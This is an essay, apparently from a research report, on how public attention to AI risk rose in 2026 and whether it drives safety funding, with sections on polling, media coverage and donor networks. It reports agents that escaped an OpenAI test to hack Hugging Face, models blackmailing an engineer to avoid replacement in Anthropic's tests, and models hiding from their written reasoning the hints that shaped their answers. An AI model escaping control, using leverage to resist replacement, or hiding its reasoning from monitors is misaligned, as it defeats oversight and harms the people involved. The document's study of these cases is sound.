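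Coverage also fades. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that most domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts are worried but the public has hardly noticed. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, interest declines, and another issue takes over, though the first problem may be largely unsolved.

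Public concern about AI agents hacking computer systems reached the alarm stage of the cycle in July 2026. Some of the debate has already moved on to the drawbacks of responding, especially the fear that the United States would fall behind China if it slowed down. Concern about dependence on AI is still at the beginning of the cycle. Some experts are worried, but there has been no dramatic event.

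Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most problems, because pollution was visible, threatened almost everyone and could be blamed on a few rich and powerful companies. AI has at least the last of these features. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AI also keeps producing new events, each of which can restart the cycle. Interest peaked in September 2026, and three months later it is too early to know whether it will last.

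A short burst of attention can have lasting effects. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared Downs's cycle with changes in American government organisations and found that organisational activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. An agency founded then may keep working on the problem long after the press has lost interest.

### From ChatGPT to a viral resignation

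OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let millions of people try a capable language model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the many thousands who signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Neither the letter nor the statement contained new research, and who signed them was a large part of the news. In November the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

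In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face hack had escaped from a test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually drew 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). They asked for the means to slow down, which is milder than asking for a slowdown now, but the distinction was easily lost. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development.

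On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days after the resignation, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. X counts views rather than people, so the number of people reached was probably much lower.

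Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike had co-led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, while Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months. Coxon also didn't reveal a new danger. He worried about what competition might lead the companies to do, but he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

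Timing probably helped Coxon's resignation get attention a lot. When Leike resigned in 2024, a dangerous AI agent was still hypothetical for most people, while Coxon resigned less than two months after the public had learned of a real one. Coxon's language was also much blunter than Leike's, and insiders quickly backed him up. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Singh describes the alignment problem as having "made headlines" when one person quit, although researchers had been writing about it for more than a decade.

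The hack and the resignation got politicians' attention. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. According to a magazine article that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI had previously struggled to get lawmakers' attention, but when he now arrived to meet one representative, about six came through the room to ask questions such as how much time was left. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks the two events did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress, though he expects that overcoming a presidential veto would take another event at least as shocking.

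### What people believe and what they vote on

Polls measure both opinion, which is what people think about an issue, and salience, which is how important they consider it compared with other issues. News stories often confuse the two. A voter can want strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

Poll results on whether AI threatens human survival depend heavily on how the question is worded, so campaigners can quote the figure that suits them. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A week later, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 62 percent of registered voters said the technology could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. When the ABC poll asked how high the risk of extinction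 was, only 33 percent said it was high. These answers are compatible because a person can be somewhat concerned about a risk that seems fairly low.

The 62 percent was roughly the same as in August 2025, almost a year before the Hugging Face hack. AI's salience to voters changed much more. In early 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. By October it was 22nd, about level with crime. David Shor, who heads the firm, wrote that AI's salience had increased as much in one week as in the whole previous year. The events of the summer seem to have persuaded few people that AI could threaten humanity, but they made many who already believed this care more.

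AI was still far from voters' top priority. In Pew's October survey, 44 percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the midterm elections, compared with 84 percent for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. Rankings also vary with the method. Blue Rose placed AI 29th, already ahead of guns and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, but Pew placed it just behind both several months later.

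Low salience helps explain why popular rules can take so long to pass. In Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), midterm voters favoured more regulation of AI's risks by 48 points. The question made people choose between two positions on AI, so the margin doesn't show how many would change their vote over the issue. In an April survey of senior congressional staff, reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters. Wiblin guessed after the election that AI had been the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing to the Democrats. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's ranking, unless he was also counting anger about data centres and electricity bills.

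### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think the more dramatic risks get attention at the expense of harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans, deepfake pornography and false information. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. The argument has a sound basis, because newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. If a vivid but speculative danger fills both, people AI has already harmed may wait longer for help.

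Critics also suspect the companies' motives. A writer for Flux asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the calls to worry about existential risk, and suggested that worrying about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with immediate harms. On this view, the 2023 statement on extinction let company leaders appear responsible without changing their products.

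*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

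Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop. If warnings of extinction make individuals care less about present harms, the effect is probably small.

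But the experiments measured what people think just after reading a few headlines. Participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas editors have limited front-page space and committees have limited time, so attention to rogue AI can leave less for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the evidence about individuals but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as open questions. Researchers could study newsrooms by counting stories about present harms before and after each surge of interest in extinction risk. To study budgets, they would need records of what funders cut or turned down.

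Defenders of the warnings have a reply that doesn't depend on these experiments. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the more unlikely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His argument is a good reason for some people to study extinction, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much news coverage the subject should get.

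The suspicion about motives fits some speakers better than others. Coxon said his warning was not a marketing stunt, and he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Mowshowitz argues that companies discourage current employees from discussing existential risk, which would be odd if they saw such talk as good advertising. This is reasonable, but a company might want the publicity and still want to control the message.

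Even people who most fear extinction may have practical reasons to talk about other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The lead authors work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, so they have first-hand experience of the problem but also a stake in the answer. They published before Coxon's resignation, which brought an extinction warning to an enormous audience, though it is unclear whether those viewers will act on it.

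### Why some safety findings become news

Most safety research never reaches a general newspaper. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed qualities that make an event more likely to become news, such as unfolding between one edition and the next, having a clear meaning, involving well-known people or countries, and being bad. A paper about a small change in an error rate usually has none of these qualities. A safety finding has a much better chance of coverage if an AI system appears to act on its own, one vivid example can stand for the whole result, and readers have heard of the company.

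Anthropic's blackmail tests had all of this. In May 2025 the company published a safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The BBC and many other outlets put the blackmail in their headlines. In June, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the tests to 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 percent of runs.

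Another Anthropic study from the same spring, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), received far less coverage, mostly in the technology press. Researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer, then checked whether models that used the hint mentioned it in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. The finding matters a lot for safety because developers read this reasoning to catch misbehavior, and it may leave out what they most need to know. But the study has no victim and no threat, and a journalist would have to explain what written reasoning is before readers could see the problem. Both studies came from the same company within about three months, so the company's fame alone doesn't explain the difference in coverage.

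Critics objected that the researchers had staged the blackmail by inventing the affair, putting the evidence where the model would find it and leaving the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. A model trained on a lot of fiction might simply continue the story that such a setting suggests. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Many readers of the headlines would have missed this, and could easily have taken 96 percent to be the rate at which ordinary assistants blackmail people.

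In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on AI scheming by comparing it to the 1970s studies that tried to teach apes language. Researchers in those studies relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. Summerfield and his colleagues wanted scheming research to have clearer theories and proper control conditions. News stories tend to leave out theories and controls, so a weak experiment with a good anecdote can get more coverage than a careful experiment that lacks one.

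A staged test can still be useful, as a crash test is. Anthropic also checked whether Claude Opus 4 was just playing along with the test. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence that it wasn't just playing along. But the check relies on the model's written reasoning, and the less famous study had found that such reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer.

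## Does attention bring money, or does money buy attention?

Anthropic's blackmail tests made headlines around the world, but it is hard to tell whether such headlines bring more money to safety research. Funding and attention have both grown since 2023. Officials may have funded research because the news alarmed voters, or donors may have funded the campaigns that made the news. More capable models could have caused both, by frightening the public while making investors in AI rich. Researchers in other fields have separated cause from effect more successfully because they could compare thousands of similar decisions.

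### News coverage and disaster relief

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student near Atlanta shot six classmates, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, on a quieter news day, a similar storm in India had made the evening news. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

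*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this was a coincidence, using records of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The evening news covered about 10 percent of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19 percent.

Worse disasters attract more coverage and more relief, so coverage and relief would rise together even if coverage had no effect on officials' decisions. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for things that changed the coverage without changing how much help the victims needed. They used the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that news programmes gave to their top three stories, which goes up when something big happens elsewhere.

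When the top three news stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. During the Olympics, it was about 5 points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. If the lost coverage explains the lost relief, then for a disaster that makes the news only on a quiet day, coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 points (3 divided by 4). A fuller estimate, which uses both the length of the top stories and the Olympics and adjusts for the number of victims, is 68 points, although the true figure could plausibly be as low as 20.

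For most disasters the effect is much smaller. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to bring relief whatever the news showed, and many small disasters would have received none even with coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is at most 16 points.

News coverage also favours some kinds of disaster. A drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that kills one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) similarly found heavy coverage of earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and less of floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, in 135 million articles from 123 countries. Officials and the public probably notice a sudden AI incident sooner than a gradual harm.

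The finding about borderline cases probably carries over to AI, so publicity should matter most for projects that officials might or might not fund. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because an ambassador could declare a disaster within days and release at most $25,000 at first, while a government that wants a research institute has to find staff and several years of funding. AI has also had only a handful of widely reported incidents, too few to repeat the Olympics test.

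### What patients' groups won from research budgets

Medical research is a closer comparison, because the money pays for science and the campaigns last for years. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. According to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*, she compared federal research spending on each disease with its death toll, the tax records of nonprofits devoted to it, and its advocates' testimony to Congress. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more than the others. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports her estimate that each extra $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research money the next year.

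A campaigner shouldn't expect that return, because groups may lobby hardest when they sense that Congress is ready to spend. Still, the lobbying came before the spending, which is some evidence that it caused it. Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat's study of 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008 suggests a more modest effect. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* reports that lobbying and the requests it prompted from Congress affected 3 to 15 percent of new spending on rare diseases by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Lobbying worked particularly well when there had also been a scientific advance or a rise in deaths.

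Advocacy also changed how people argued about the budget. AIDS activists won so much funding that campaigners for other diseases began to compare "dollars per death". In 1984 Rose Kushner, a breast cancer campaigner, pointed out that the NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012). Spending gradually came to match death rates more closely, although NIH officials would have preferred to follow scientific criteria. Lung and liver cancer still gained less than their death tolls would predict, apparently because people blame the patients for smoking or drinking. Pancreatic cancer is at a disadvantage for a different reason, which is that many patients die before they have time to campaign.

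In *Budget Battles*, Best (2019) found that competition between diseases for funding was rarely zero-sum, though the Los Angeles Times described it as close to that. Best also found that campaigns were most successful when the whole NIH budget was growing. AI safety funding is growing fast, so a successful campaign about chatbots and children needn't take money away from research on misalignment. That could change if total funding stopped growing.

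Unlike disease research, AI safety has no patients to lobby for it. Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death can testify to Congress, but no one can testify as a survivor of a global AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Most of the people who speak about that danger are researchers and paid advocates, which makes it easier for opponents to call the concern artificial. Campaigners also can't use a death count to show that misalignment gets less than its share of funding.

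### How much it costs to change a scientist's subject

Extra money achieves little if researchers don't want to do the work. When Congress asks for research on a disease, the NIH tends to respond with a targeted call for proposals, typically worth $2 million to $3 million. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to move to a new topic. Myers compared the aims of each call with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied.

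Scientists mostly applied for funding on subjects they already studied. The size of the budget affected whether they applied, but far less than the subject's similarity to their past work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 percent of scientists whose work was closest to a call's subject had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

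Myers (2019) estimated in a London School of Economics blog article that changing a scientist's work by 30 percent would take roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than any of the NIH's common grants pays. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a small shift required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

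Myers compared proposals of equal quality whose chances of winning a grant differed only because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four or five years. The extra cost may still have been worthwhile, because the targeted calls attracted more productive scientists.

Changing research topics is probably easier in AI than in biology. A biologist may have spent a decade learning to work with one organism, whereas a machine-learning researcher can study safety with much of the same software and the same chips as before. Safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences has risen steeply since 2019, mostly because of papers by authors from outside the field's usual institutions. Many researchers therefore seem to have switched to safety without a safety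 grant. Persuading them to take up agent foundations would cost funders more, because the mathematics is further from what they know.

The NIH's grants had a temporary effect, and the same could be true of grants made in response to a scare. If donors make a two-year burst of grants after an incident like the Hugging Face hack, researchers might publish papers while the money lasts and then leave for better-paid work.

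### Which came first in AI safety?

Governance is a natural place to look for an effect of public attention, since politicians have to care about AI before they will regulate it. In the genealogy dataset, which is missing many grants, governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. At first sight, this looks like a response to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it.

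The public debate that followed ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 may have helped to keep grants growing, but it can't have started the growth. Grants rose from $1.5 million in 2020 to $3.6 million in 2021, nearly tripled to $10.3 million in 2022, and grew by 79 percent in 2023. More than half of the increase from 2020 to 2023 came before the debate began.

The trend also depends heavily on the starting year. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. That grant was three times the recorded total for 2023. If it were counted in full in 2019, the data would show a fall since then instead of a rise.

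Government money fits better with the theory that attention brings money. Britain announced £100 million for its AI taskforce in April 2023, a month after the open letter that called for a pause. By the Bletchley summit that November, Britain and the United States both planned AI safety institutes. Governments were absent from the genealogy's early years but account for 24 percent of the events it records from 2024 to mid-2026. The grants in the genealogy include $159 million from the British institute and its forerunner, and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research.

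But ministers could try ChatGPT for themselves, and they may have reacted to it more than to the letter. Britain also wanted the taskforce to strengthen the country's own AI capabilities, so fear wasn't the only motive. The institutes came soon after the public debate, which is consistent with the debate having caused them but doesn't prove it.

Private donors explain their decisions differently. Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the growth of its AI grants in 2026, neither of which concerns public opinion. First, many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. So does the head of its AI and biosecurity work, because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, the companies' revenue growth and personal use of the tools. Second, Coefficient expects a wave of new money from other donors and wants organisations to be ready for it.

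The timing mostly supports this account. Coefficient more than doubled its commitments in 2025, a year before the Hugging Face hack, and was working on faster grantmaking in the spring of 2026. The hack may still have affected particular grants. When Coefficient describes its 2026 grant to Redwood Research, it mentions that Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the hack. Funders also like to think they follow evidence rather than headlines, so their explanations can't settle the question.

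Funding also depends on donors' wealth, which doesn't always rise and fall with public attention. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety in 2022. It collapsed that November, the month ChatGPT was released. Public attention soared soon afterward but couldn't replace the lost money. The current boom similarly depends on AI companies. The technology news site TNW points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate donations all get their value from the same few firms.

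More capable models can therefore produce the whole pattern even if publicity has no effect. As models improve, the public becomes alarmed, grantmakers conclude that time is short, and the shares that donors give away rise in value. To isolate the effect of attention, a researcher would need a case where only attention jumped. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 comes close, since it revealed no new danger and involved no new model. Once funders have published their grant decisions, comparing those made in the months before and after the resignation would be a useful test.

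### Paying for journalism, videos and campaigns

Donors also pay for attention directly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, places early-career reporters in newsrooms and makes grants for reporting on AI. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator pays people who make videos, podcasts and other online content about AI risks. Coefficient has an open call for projects that bring people into the field, and Manifund lists media among the areas it covers.

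A reporting grant pays for time to investigate, and the reporter may conclude that a danger is exaggerated or that a safety group has behaved badly. Someone paid to raise awareness of a risk has much less freedom to decide that it is small. But a reporting grant still lets the donor influence which subjects get covered, because a newsroom with a donor-funded AI reporter will publish more about AI, even if an editor controls what that reporter writes.

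Some of the spending seems to have helped people react to the events of summer 2026. Donation-funded MIRI turned from research to communications, and two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports that Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction directly from reading the book, and that this helped him and others react to the hack and Coxon's resignation. The hack would have been news anyway, but a politician who had already read the argument could see sooner what it might mean.

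Research grants can also bring attention. In August 2026 Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face hack. It gave journalists and congressional staff a detailed account that didn't come from OpenAI. Donors who had funded either group's technical work therefore helped shape the public debate without making a media grant.

Spending more doesn't guarantee an audience. *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary with an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews, sold the equivalent of about 64,000 cinema tickets and largely disappeared after one weekend. Coxon's viral posts came from an account with no followers. Money can't reliably produce the events that make people want to hear from writers, researchers and campaigners, but it can keep them at work until one happens.

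### The charge of manufactured alarm

Critics think donors have created much of the public concern about AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, argued on X that public distrust of AI is manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

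Wojick argues in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All* that groups that receive money to deal with a danger have a reason to exaggerate it, because a bigger scare brings in more donations. Best's findings about disease lobbying make this plausible for public money. The argument applies less well to the largest AI safety donors, who were worried before most voters had heard of the problem, but their grantees still have a reason to tell them that the danger is growing.

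Critics are right that most of the money comes from a few people. A legislator who hears the same warning from a think tank, a testing organisation and a youth campaign may count three independent opinions even if all three have the same donor. This can mislead even when no grantee lies, because donors can fund people who already agree with them, and the funding makes those people easier to hear.

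#### What the totals combine

The size of the network is much less certain. Weiss-Blatt's map gives a total of $2.879 billion. In an earlier post on X, which *Test Information Space* reproduces, she explained that two previous summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

That $665 million came from a gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made to the institute in 2021. The institute could hold much of it in reserve for years, while the other sums include grants that donors had already paid to organisations. Adding the two gives an idea of the network's resources but not of its spending, let alone its spending on publicity. The totals also cover work to study the risk as well as to reduce it, with no distinction between a grant for testing a model in a laboratory and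 one for a television advertisement.

A New York Post column by Lydia Moynihan, reposted on bubbles.town, cites even larger totals from the Bull Moose Project. According to that group's report, a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building come to about $1.5 billion for 2024 to 2026, even if it reaches this year's target, so the $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of money for other causes. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development had received much more than AI for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The pledges are also a poor measure of AI campaigning, because donors such as Anthropic's founders have promised money to charity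 in general.

The column also reports $611 million in political giving, which combines donations to candidates, nearly all of them Democrats, with money for advocacy groups. Separate figures for the two would be more useful, as would the share of the advocacy that concerned AI.

#### The Stanford Review's investigation

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to build public support for slowing AI down. It presented the Hugging Face hack, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, the investigation by METR and Redwood, and Coxon's resignation as parts of one campaign.

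Its best evidence concerns the resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. Three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, and the chief lawyer of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Coxon's own account was less than a week old. Someone clearly planned the announcement. A planned announcement can still be sincere, though, and people who resign in protest often speak to a reporter first.

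The newspaper also showed that the letter had organisational support from two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. The letter was therefore not entirely spontaneous, although the nonprofits' help was public. Encode's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

Much of the remaining evidence consists of personal connections, such as old jobs, forum accounts, shared donors, a marriage and past relationships. The newspaper would have found these connections even if each group had acted alone. One funder supplies most of the field's outside money, so two safety groups will often share a donor, and many of the researchers met through the same student societies and institutes.

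It also described the letter as a call to slow down, which is a common mistake. The event that started everything began in one of OpenAI's own tests, and no donor arranged it.

#### What the funding can and cannot prove

Evidence about who paid for a claim is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show that it's false. Cancer charities also pay for publicity about a real disease. A critic who thinks METR misdescribed the hack would need to find the mistake in its report. The Stanford Review itself accepts that the campaign's recommendations might reduce existential risk.

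Public opinion also does not fit the theory well. Many Americans dislike AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres, which are not the main subjects of safety donors' campaigns. Voters' belief that AI could threaten humankind barely changed over the year to September 2026, even as safety budgets grew. Campaigns may well have made the issue more prominent, but there is little sign that they created the distrust.

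AI companies and their investors also pay for influence. The New York Post's column quotes Nathan Leamer, who complains that a "huge ecosystem" pushes doomerism. Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the political fund Leading the Future. The fund's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the end of 2025, it had raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation.

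Some company money supports AI regulation. Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which backs candidates who want stronger AI rules. According to the Stanford Review, Anthropic is also the largest contributor to Representative Jay Obernolte's campaign committee and the second-largest to Representative Ted Lieu's. Both introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack. Critics have good reason to ask what Anthropic wants in return, but the same question applies to the companies spending against regulation, so the fair response is to demand the same disclosure from everyone.

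### When publicity drives money away

A cause that becomes well known also attracts opponents. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its senior officials called the movement's ideology dangerous. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpret such attacks as attempts to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws. The movement is an easy target because its members are mostly young, highly educated and left-leaning. A White House memo accused it of caring more about shrimp than about families, a reference to its work on animal welfare.

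Political attacks can affect who gives and receives funding. Officials may avoid grantees that their superiors have denounced, and a university may not want a donor whose name brings angry phone calls. Labels can become a liability even when the work continues. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Dario Amodei, an early figure in effective altruism, now distances himself from the movement.

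Political spending can provoke a backlash and reduce discussion of AI. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that if newly rich AI employees give to only a few highly visible political groups, they will mobilise opponents and make politicians suspicious. In his account, conspicuous spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI altogether.

Leicht's main example is a draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the federal testing centre, but also overridden many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht worries that other politicians will conclude that proposing any new idea about AI safety could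 make them the target of an attack advertisement.

Leicht liked the bill, but the group may have been right to hold out for a better one. He accepts that the group's strategy was reasonable, since growing public concern could strengthen its position later. Still, a donor who cares about technical safety might be surprised to have paid for an attack on a bill that included it. Some donors may decide not to give to politics at all, which Leicht sees as a real possibility for employees who can't find a group that shares their views.

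Funders have begun to protect their reputations, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did when it withdrew a researcher's grant. Astralis Foundation refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend. This answers the charge that Coefficient could profit from those investments, but not concerns about where Moskovitz's fortune came from.

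These precautions have drawbacks. A funder that avoids controversy may reject a blunt but accurate critic of an AI company and choose a project nobody will object to. Researchers who depend on such funders may learn to say less in public, even when they have found something people ought to know.

So far the attacks don't seem to have reduced public concern. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they report that hostility to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began. Coxon's resignation came at about the same time, so the attacks may have had no effect or may have slowed the rise. Robinson sees the scrutiny as an opportunity, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He points to attendance at the movement's October conference in New York as a sign of recovery, but attendance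 doesn't show whether donors are more willing to give.

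## How does donor fatigue work, and what else makes donors stop?

Donor fatigue is a fall in a donor's willingness to give, caused by repeated appeals or long exposure to a cause. Donors who stop because they have lost a fortune or expect a billionaire to pay may care as much as ever, though people often use the term for any drop in donations. Charities need to know why a donor stopped, because a few months without appeals might bring back a tired donor but can't bring back one whose shares have collapsed.

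At least five things can make someone give less, and each should leave different traces in the records.

| Cause | What giving should look like | What might bring the donor back |
|---|---|---|
| Weariness from repeated appeals | Falls as the same person gets more requests, even if nothing else changes | Fewer requests, or a break |
| Numbing to large or distant harms | Rises little, or even falls, as the number of victims grows | A description that makes the harm easier to picture |
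| Belief that others will pay | Falls when a large funder arrives, and shifts to projects that funder can't support | Evidence of a gap, or an offer to match gifts |
| Costs to time and reputation | Falls most for projects that need a lot of attention or defending, however cheap they are | Somebody trusted to share the work and the criticism |
| Loss of wealth | Falls across all causes at once, in step with the donor's assets | A recovery in asset prices |

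Strictly speaking, only weariness and numbing are fatigue, because they change how much a donor wants to help. Several causes can also act together. For example, a donor whose shares have halved may also have less patience with a controversial grantee.

### What research on other charities shows

Psychologists have studied numbing extensively. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) reported four studies of how people respond to children in need. The first two measured feelings through self-reports and physical responses, and linked stronger feelings to a higher value placed on the lives at risk. Compassion could start to decline as soon as a second life was in danger. In the third study, the decline reversed when the researchers described several lives as more of a single unit. The fourth extended the findings to scenarios framed as losses.

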